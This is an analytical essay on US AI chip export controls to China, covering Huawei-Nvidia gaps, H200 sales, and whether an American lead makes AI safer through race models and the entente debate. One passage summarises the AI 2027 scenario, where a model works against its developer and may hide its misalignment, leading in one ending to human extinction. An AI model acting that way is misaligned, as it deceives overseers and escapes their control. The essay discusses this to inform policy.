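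Chinese AI chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Epoch AI expects the lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030 because Nvidia is improving too.

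A chip's usefulness depends on its software, memory bandwidth and networking as well as its rated speed. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei's less mature software probably makes its chips worse in practice than their specifications suggest. However, its 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, might match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters most for much of inference. Huawei can also link 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Huawei's chips are therefore more useful for running models than for training them. Epoch AI has found that China's top developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, still relied mainly on Nvidia.

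### Have the controls backfired?

Graylin argues that chip scarcity forced Chinese companies to become more efficient, and that the loss of American suppliers gave China a reason to build its own chips. These two claims need separate answers.

DeepSeek and its rivals get strong models out of little compute, and scarcity must have encouraged them to do so. Their efficiency has made the controls hurt less, but there is no sign that it has turned the controls into an advantage for China. How far a developer gets depends roughly on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If the controls leave a company with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have bought, scarcity must make its methods four times as efficient as they would otherwise have become just to make up for the loss. To gain on its American rivals, the company must also keep those methods from them. But Chinese laboratories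 publish detailed papers with each major release, as Graylin says, so an American company can apply the same methods to many more chips.

The self-reliance claim is stronger. With official Nvidia sales paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least on paper. Zhipu and DeepSeek have begun to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Nvidia would have met most of this demand if the US government had let it.

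Huawei, however, is limited by supply rather than demand. The controls on finished chips bring it customers, but those on memory and chipmaking tools stop it from serving most of them. Even in 2025, its leading chip contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both Korean firms. China might also have moved away from Nvidia without the US controls. Beijing restricted purchases of the H20 and required Chinese companies to seek approval for the H200, and IFP expects it to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington does. Graylin concedes that the controls on chipmaking have held China back in the short term, and estimates that Chinese alternatives are one or two generations behind.

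The controls could still leave China with a better chip industry than it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028, as new Chinese plants open. Huawei also plans to get around some of SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip made this way is not due until 2030. Any benefit to China from the controls would arrive in the 2030s, so someone who expects superintelligence before then has less reason to worry about it than someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

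### Chinese AI without the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and a before-and-after comparison does not work either. BIS issued the first rule in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. There was hardly any race in language models before the controls began, so there is no earlier gap to compare with today's gap of about seven months.

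The controls also have not been in full force for most of the time since. Nvidia kept selling China weakened chips, including almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the licence requirement of April 2025. The Chinese models that drew worldwide attention in 2025 ran largely on chips that China had bought legally or used before enforcement tightened, so they are weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

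Some of the sevenfold gap in compute would exist without any controls, because Chinese firms have less AI revenue to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But the controls still account for part of the gap. Smuggled servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and companies that pay that much would surely buy more at the ordinary price, unless Beijing prevented them.

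The controls have reduced Chinese compute, probably by a lot, and less compute means weaker models or later ones. It is unknown whether this has delayed Chinese AI by two months or a year. The next year should narrow that range somewhat, because Huawei's stock of foreign memory is running out and the grace period in the November rule on chip rental ends in February 2027. If compute matters as much as supporters of the controls believe, the gap between American and Chinese models should grow beyond its current six to nine months by the end of 2027.

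## Would selling more chips to China serve the United States better?

President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip was the first large test of whether the United States gains more by selling chips to China than by withholding them. Supporters expected the sales to keep Chinese developers on American technology, and opponents expected them to give away much of the American advantage in compute. A year later neither has happened, because Beijing rejected most of the chips. There is now evidence on most of the steps in each argument, and on balance it favours the opponents.

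### The case for selling

The argument for selling is strongest if China will eventually get adequate AI chips whatever Washington does. The open questions are then who gets paid for them and whose software Chinese engineers learn to use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States does best when the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and can buy more of them than anyone else. He and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, defended the H200 decision on similar grounds. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy*, call the policy "strategic obsolescence," in which the United States sells its rival last year's chip and keeps this year's, to gain both revenue and a dependent customer.

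The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the case in more detail in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*. Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which has a large stock of libraries and tools. Huawei has a rival platform called CANN. Switching between them causes costly delays, so a company that has moved may not want to move back. ITIF concludes that a ban pushes Chinese developers to switch to CANN, the one move Washington should want to prevent. A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia also helps pay for American research instead of Huawei's next chip. ITIF opposed the government's 25% cut because it takes money from the research that the sales are supposed to fund.

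ITIF also plays down what China would gain. It says that China already has about a quarter of the world's computing capacity, with some to spare, and that electricity is now a tighter bottleneck than chips. Epoch AI's estimate of China's share is far lower, at about 10%, and a surplus is hard to reconcile with the strong Chinese demand for H200s that ITIF describes a few paragraphs later. The point about electricity supports the case against selling more chips, because China has plenty of power but few good chips, and so could put extra ones to use.

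### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who covers AI policy, responded within about a day of Trump's announcement with *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. He writes that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China, and that no Chinese company would make a better chip than the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, and even then only in small numbers. A Chinese data centre full of H200s would cost about 50% more than an American one full of Blackwells for the same training work, and two to six times as much for inference, but a government that cares enough about AI can pay those premiums. The forecast about Chinese chips has held up so far, as they had still not matched the H200 in November 2026, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import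 approval*.

Mowshowitz then disputes that sales would slow China's own chip industry. Beijing treats that industry as a matter of national security and has a huge home market for it, so it will build as fast as it can either way. The market researcher IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% to 678,000 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Supporters of sales can fairly read these figures as Huawei filling the space Nvidia left.

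But Huawei was also turning customers away. DeepSeek's founder told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000, according to a leaked transcript reported in Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. If it is accurate, a company that bought H200s instead of Huawei chips would have left those chips for another customer. Huawei might have had to charge less, but it would have sold about as many chips.

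Mowshowitz calls the American "tech stack" a mirage, because a model trained on one kind of chip will usually run on another with a modest loss of efficiency. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. A Chinese company would use its H200s to build and run Chinese models, so the sale would not spread American ones.

ITIF is right that leaving Nvidia is hard. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping the Huawei chips for inference. Some of the trouble may have come from the hardware and not from CANN, Huawei's software, but either way DeepSeek could not switch at will.

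That dependence, however, did not require the H200. In October 2026, after four years of controls, China's largest internet companies still wanted more Nvidia hardware than Nvidia could make. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had by then ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card weak enough to export, at a total list price of over $35 billion. They wanted the cards mainly for inference, the job Chinese chips do best, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

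This also weakens the argument about research money. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion in China from licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. That was about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue. A fully open Chinese market would be worth much more, $50 billion by Huang's estimate. But while chips are scarce, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else. When BIS restricted chip rental in November, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that total revenue would not change because the backlog of orders was so long, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The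 Vanguard USA, 2026). If Nvidia can lose that much Chinese demand without losing revenue, regaining it would not pay for much new research until supply catches up.

### Does a chip sold to China mean one fewer at home?

The last step in Mowshowitz's argument is that every exported chip would otherwise have gone to an American customer. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that this is not so, but BIS gave no method for checking. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) provides one. Mowshowitz took many of his figures from IFP's earlier work, so the study is hardly a neutral test of his claim. Even so, it supports only part of it.

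IFP finds weak evidence that exporting chips already in stock deprives American buyers of them. Nvidia's worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. Nvidia was left with about 700,000 unsold H200s. Some American buyers might still have wanted them at the price offered to China, reportedly $27,000, which was below online prices of about $30,000 to $34,000. But large customers negotiate private discounts and may already have been able to pay less than $27,000. IFP says BIS would need confidential order books to settle the question.

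However, IFP says that making new H200s for China hurts American customers if the H200 shares a scarce input with chips that Americans want, and Americans would otherwise have got that input. IFP examines three inputs.

- **Wafers**, the silicon discs on which a plant prints the processors. TSMC makes the H200 on an older process than the newest chips, but the two processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. The head of TSMC said in November 2025 that demand for the newer process was three times what the company could supply.
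- **High-bandwidth memory.** The three main suppliers had sold all they could make in 2026. One of them, Micron, said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory.
- **Packaging**, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC had sold out of this too until at least the middle of 2026, and Nvidia had reserved more than half of the year's capacity.

The third condition is the hardest to prove, because outsiders can't see how the companies would otherwise have used the capacity. Nvidia came close to demonstrating it in early March 2026. While Beijing delayed import approvals, the company reportedly stopped making H200s and moved the capacity to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to meet American demand.

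The tradeoff is easiest to measure in memory. An H200 uses six stacks of it, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight of the same type. The memory for 100,000 H200s would supply 100,000 × 6/8 = 75,000 B200s. A B200 is much faster, with a TPP of 36,000 against 15,832, so the United States gives up about 1.7 times as much computing power as China receives. This is an upper limit, since IFP assumes that suppliers cannot make any extra memory. They can make more over several years. Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion by October, and it attributed the latest rise mainly to long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). However, IFP expected the memory shortage to ease little in 2026.

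IFP's estimate of up to a million chips is the most the rule could allow, not a forecast of sales. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. IFP assumes that roughly half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States. The rule allows China half as many as the United States, or nearly 790,000. AMD's equivalent chip adds about 30,000, and IFP rounds the total up to a million in case the sales records are incomplete. A million such chips would provide about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in the year. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

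### Beijing's answer

Chinese commentators disagreed about whether China should buy the chips. Wang and Delach, who read state newspapers and commentary close to policymakers, found that those in favor argued that China has the engineers and the products but lacks computing power. Training still goes better on Nvidia's chips, they reasoned, so refusing them would mean slower models and a weaker position against the United States.

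One objection was that Washington could cut off supply again, as it had with the H20, leaving companies that had built around the chip exposed. Others feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed orders and experience. Security officials suspected backdoors in Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia denied. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that routing every H200 through the United States added to the suspicion.

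The last objection was to CUDA. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an interview warning that Nvidia uses the platform to lock customers in. Chinese officials agreed with ITIF and the American sellers that the chips would create dependence, but treated that as a reason to refuse them. It is difficult to make customers dependent after telling them that is the aim, and the H20 episode had already shown how that dependence might be used.

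Beijing settled on rationing, and early in 2026 it authorised about 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It attached conditions and considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with each order. In March Huang announced that Nvidia had orders and approval from both governments, and was restarting production. By May the United States had licensed ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget reported that the buyers had held back after guidance from Beijing. In mid-July the head of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

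The first substantial deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. China's state planning agency approved every purchase separately and wanted most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong. That was close to a refusal, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* shows. The roughly 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was then holding would draw about 625 megawatts, more than the total capacity of Hong Kong's data centres, which is about 581 megawatts.

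By November some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had about 10,000 each on the mainland, and small quantities had come in by indirect routes, CNA reported. As a rough check, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would equal about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, though Nvidia did not say how much of the money came from that model, and some of the chips may never have left Hong Kong. Tens of thousands are therefore probably in use on the mainland. Nvidia gave no reason for ending its licensed shipments in November.

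The refusal was expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier, while hundreds of thousands of the chips sat across the border. Beijing was evidently willing to slow its own developers to protect its chipmakers.

### Whose predictions held up?

Supporters of chip sales were right that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips and found them hard to replace for training. But they overestimated how much influence Washington would gain over what those companies used by lifting the American ban, because Beijing could impose its own. ITIF did recognize this obstacle, noting that in September 2025 Beijing had told companies to stop buying Nvidia products, and it urged Washington to bargain for market access. A year of trade talks produced an allowance of perhaps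 10,000 chips per company.

Mowshowitz was right that Beijing would put its own chips first and that the H200 would remain better than any Chinese chip. The large loss of American advantage he warned of did not happen, but he had also said that the sale would do little harm and little good if China refused the chips, as its leaders then did. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had said the best hope was that they would block the chips, but declined to bet on it.

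Selling the H200 failed to make China dependent on American chips, and IFP thinks Nvidia probably took capacity from American customers to make about 250,000 H200s in early 2026. By IFP's conversion rate between H200s and B200s, that delayed up to 190,000 B200s, and many of the H200s may now be sitting unused in Hong Kong. The small number delivered is also a poor guide to what future sales would look like. Beijing can change its mind faster than anyone can build a chip plant, and if Beijing and Nvidia both relented, 600,000 chips could enter China within weeks. This leaves open whether a larger Chinese share of the world's compute would be dangerous or, as some defenders of trade believe, would help keep the peace.

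### Selling Blackwell later

In an interview from Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips in "two years or three years", because something better would have replaced them by then, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. In early December he said that China should not get two forthcoming chips that surpass Blackwell, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026). These remarks suggest a rule under which China may buy each generation of chips after a fixed delay.

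Such a rule keeps Chinese buyers a fixed number of years behind American ones, while the chips they can buy keep getting better. If the best chips double in power every two years, a two-year delay always leaves Chinese buyers with chips half as powerful as the best American ones. If China's own chips are four years behind, they are a quarter as powerful, so the rule doubles what a Chinese data centre can do with a given number of chips. The American chips China can buy remain twice as powerful as its own as long as its lag stays at four years, and their advantage grows if the lag grows.

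Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects China's lag to grow. In December 2025, when the implied delay was 18 months, he warned in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes that no Chinese company planned to match Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, this decade. He added that Rubin would exceed the export threshold 28 times over. If he meant the TPP limit of 4,800, Rubin's TPP would be about 134,000, more than eight times the H200's. Epoch AI expects a steadier lag of three to four years. Blackwell chips began to ship around the end of 2024, so on that forecast China could make something comparable by about the time Trump proposes to sell them. Selling them would then do little to improve the quality of China's chips, but it could still greatly increase the quantity, which is the more serious shortage.

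The January rule's cap would only weakly restrain that quantity. The cap is based on all American purchases since a product's launch, so it loosens as Americans buy more of the product. Nvidia already had 3.6 million Blackwells on order in late 2025, compared with roughly 2 million H200s sold by the end of that year.

Trump also said that Blackwell would be "obsolete" in another year. That may be true for a company choosing what to buy, but old chips stay useful while computing power is scarce. The median price of renting an H200 for an hour rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025, although Blackwells were already on the market, and IFP cites Google's statement that even its eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. Chips that Americans no longer want to buy new could therefore still be used to train and run many Chinese models.

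The AI OVERWATCH Act would not necessarily stop the plan. If Congress passes the bill this month, its minimum 18-month ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would expire in mid-2028, several months before the earliest date Trump gave. Trump would still be in office to make the decision after a two-year delay, but a three-year delay would leave it to his successor, because his term ends in January 2029.

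## Does a larger American lead make AI safer?

The case against selling chips to China rests on the assumption that the world is safer with the United States well ahead. That is true if the leading developer slows down when its systems become dangerous, and if the effort to get ahead has not made everyone more reckless by then. Chip controls can keep Chinese developers months behind, but they don't guarantee either condition. American companies and officials decide how to use the extra time, and in 2026 they gave little sign of using it to be cautious.

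The physicist Max Tegmark says people who work on AI safety have increasingly split into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely", typically because its members think somebody will build superintelligence anyway and it should be their own side. The other camp, which includes Tegmark, thinks nobody should be racing.

### What a leader could do with the time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for a lead in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk in early 2025. He argued that if the United States and China are level, neither can pause without falling behind. Opponents of any American safety law can then say that it would let China jump ahead, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct". With a two-year lead, however, American developers could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be well ahead.

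A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up uses up the time for care that the lead was supposed to provide, while export controls widen the lead and preserve that time. This is how Amodei reconciles his worry about racing with his support for the controls. He returned to the idea in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. He thinks stopping AI development completely is impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on.

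Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which he says the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still, so progress becomes very fast. If most of the danger falls within this period, even a few months' lead could be valuable, provided the leader has it then.

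In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in 2025, a fictional American company finds evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, the company presses on, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, it shuts Agent-4 down, returns to a weaker model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. It can do this without losing its lead largely because the American government gives it the compute of its domestic competitors. Kokotajlo and his co-authors warned that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they did not endorse everything the characters do.

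The company in the story is also lucky in the evidence it gets. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* pointed out that Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile, and only Agent-4 actively works against its makers. Before Agent-3 there is no misalignment to find. A leader that uses its extra time too early would therefore study systems that do not yet have the problem, while one that waits too long may face a system that can hide it.

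The available time is also much shorter than Amodei had in mind. He proposed to use a quarter of a two-year lead, or six months. Released Chinese models trail American ones by about six to nine months, and a quarter of that is six to ten weeks, though unreleased American models may lengthen the lead. Nobody knows how long it would take to align a superintelligence, so ten weeks might be enough or far too short. The controls would have to widen the gap considerably to provide six months.

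### Who would misuse it less?

Amodei also wants a lead because he thinks powerful AI could make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A government with powerful AI could watch, persuade and fight without their help. He considers China the most likely source of such a dictatorship because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state.

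In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, it and the United States would have comparable systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. The outcome so far is between these two. Chinese companies together can use millions of chips, but the chips are split among many developers, and American companies have far more.

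Amodei thinks democracies could abuse AI too. He worries that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he wants an absolute ban on mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democratic governments against their own citizens. He also lists AI companies among the possible abusers, which he admits is awkward because he runs one. His company has a commercial interest in the chip controls he recommends, since they hold back its Chinese competitors and it has no chip sales to lose.

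Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stayed liberal and democratic. They doubt that it would, because an AI system that could overpower foreign armies would give the company, project leader or security agency controlling it the same advantage over everyone else in the country, making a coup much easier. A race increases this danger because developers work fast and in secret, while Congress and the courts need time and information to work out how to restrain them.

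There is a fair argument for preferring an American lead to a Chinese lead of the same size. But the largest possible American lead is not necessarily best, because rivals are one of the checks on whoever leads. The comparison between the two governments is also irrelevant to the risk of humans losing control of AI.

Amodei's two reasons also conflict. In the 2025 essay he suggested that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can help to make smarter AI systems. The leader would have to run this cycle of self-improvement quickly to make its lead last. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to spend its spare time on alignment during that same period. A government could do some of each, but more time for alignment would leave less for extending the lead.

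### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when the leader in an AI race can be careful without losing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

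Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the gap between the best team and the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and that is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the runner-up values at *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can raise its safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by overtaking:

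*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake, which would give it an expected value of 0.3. Staying behind gives it the same expected value, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
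|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The second row shows the case for chip controls. If the lead grows by half and nothing else changes, the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 10%. In the third row, enmity also grows by half, which cancels the whole benefit. The last row keeps the original lead but reduces enmity, which in this example removes the danger altogether.

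Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on this scale, so we cannot use the model to determine whether the controls have cancelled their own benefit. But the derivation shows that the enmity that matters is the runner-up's. The more Chinese leaders fear an American victory, the more risk they will accept to prevent it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei called on democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman reasonably suppose that people in Beijing and Moscow would find this alarming.

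The derivation has a more awkward implication for supporters of chip controls, because it makes a leader's safety depend on its lead over the second-place team, and in late 2026 that team is American. The controls widen the lead that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have over their Chinese competitors, but not over each other. Amodei recognizes this and wants a common legal framework to restrain companies within the democracies. Without one, the leading company may be six months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American company.

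Adding teams raises the chance of disaster. If each team's capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a team can make up for even the largest capability gap by dropping all its precautions. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five.

Oddly, with two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster in the model is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both. A team that doesn't know either capability can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, while a leader that sees a close rival has to respond by cutting safety. Real developers are close to the case where both capabilities are known, since they and outside researchers constantly publish test scores.

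### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that their model simplifies the race. Every team has the same enmity toward every other, knows exactly how safe its precautions are, and chooses its level of safety once, without being able to adjust it during the race. The model also has no government. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding a regulator and pointed out that some precautions make a system work better, so taking them does not always slow a team down. Both changes would generally make the race less dangerous.

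Other omissions make the model overstate how much a lead improves safety. In the model, a team gets nothing for winning by a wide margin, so the leader may as well turn all its spare capability into safety. A real company could use that capability to earn revenue or to strengthen its position against the next competitor. The model also treats the lead and the enmity between teams as independent inputs, although a government that takes chips away from a rival may well change both. Finally, the model doesn't allow the losing side to attack the winner's data centres.

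I would not use the model to estimate any actual risk, and its authors did not intend that.

### The case against racing at all

Amodei's 2024 essay advocates an alliance of democracies that gets to powerful AI first, a strategy he and the RAND Corporation call the "entente". Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also known as *The Hopium Wars*, argues that this strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China. The winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser, but Tegmark argues that if nobody can control superintelligence, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. He calls this a suicide race. His conclusion depends on the claim that developers will know how to build superintelligence before they know how to control it. Amodei regards misalignment as a real risk but rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

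Katzke and Futerman try to avoid that dispute. They accept two premises held by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. An advantage that decisive would have to come suddenly, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. Developers would also find it hardest to keep control during a sudden jump in ability, since methods that worked on one month's system might fail on the next month's.

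A government that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might attack first, with hackers or missiles. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this. China might not understand what was at stake, in which case there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to have time to spare. On this reasoning, a lead that gave the United States enough time for careful work would also be large enough to provoke an attack.

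That seems too strong for the present. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research, and they expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The danger would then be greatest during the months when Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to slow down and work on alignment.

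Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose American leaders are 90% confident that they could control a superintelligence, think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, and regard losing control and falling under China's power as equally bad. Building it then carries a 10% risk of such an outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk, so they build. If they were 70% confident, building would carry a 30% risk, and they would hold back.

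The other way to change the answer is to make China less likely to build it, which an agreement or chip controls might do. The example therefore supports a combination that neither camp discusses much, in which the United States denies China the chips and does not race itself. Katzke and Futerman allow for this when they say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

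They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the meaning clear.) If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds one in nine, so the two sides need only a little trust.

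But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, each side would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back, and if it were more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or tyranny at home. Someone who thinks American developers can probably keep control would choose a higher one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. These models can show which beliefs would justify restraint, but not whether governments hold them.

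### Should safety advocates help a government race well?

In May 2025, as the Trump administration was scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule, Mowshowitz published *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*. He disagreed with putting victory over China ahead of human survival, but wrote that a government that had made that choice should at least try to win. He accused the administration of giving away its advantage in compute for the sake of Nvidia's market share. The replies on LessWrong were mostly about whether he should have offered this advice.

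Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called it an example of "jumping down the slippery slope". He argued that people who think in abstractions see that a situation tends toward a bad outcome, then feel almost offended when others don't go along with it. He put *Situational Awareness* in the same category. He asked why anyone would correct a government that was racing badly, when a better race would make international cooperation harder. He compared Mowshowitz to the engineer in an old joke who is about to be executed by a jammed guillotine and tells the executioners what is wrong with it.

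A user called orthonormal replied that Mowshowitz's argument was conditional. He was addressing people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China but oppose limits on where chips go, and showing them that their own goal requires those limits. He also supports the limits for the opposite reason, that nobody should build superintelligence soon.

This is a good defence of Mowshowitz's logic, but it does not fully answer Ngo, who worried about how the argument would affect its readers. An official persuaded by Mowshowitz will protect the chips but may also become more convinced that winning is the point. How much harm that does depends on the policies being recommended. The US could tighten limits on exports to China and still slow down at home. But Mowshowitz also urged the government to build more power plants and admit more foreign talent. Ngo's objection applies more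 strongly to those measures because they would speed up American AI.

Thane Ruthenis went further than Ngo and welcomed some American mistakes. Ruthenis wrote that a mistake is bad if it speeds up others without slowing the United States, but excellent if it slows only the United States, or everyone. Even selling chips abroad might be good, in Ruthenis's view, since the buyers would make worse use of them or not use them to pursue human-level AI at all. Ruthenis saw China as a "fast follower" that would not race unless American companies provoked it. Another user, sanxiyn, objected that DeepSeek's founder had set out to overcome this habit of following.

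Ruthenis wanted about three more years before human-level AI arrives. The mistakes under discussion would delay it by much less. By IFP's figures, making H200s for China delayed at most about 5% of the Blackwells on order in late 2025. That might set American developers back a few weeks, while Chinese developers could gain hundreds of thousands of good chips. Ruthenis also conceded that keeping chips in Western hands would make it easier to ban dangerous research later. For someone who hopes for such a ban, a few weeks' delay seems too little to justify making the ban harder to achieve.

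### How Americans used their lead in 2026

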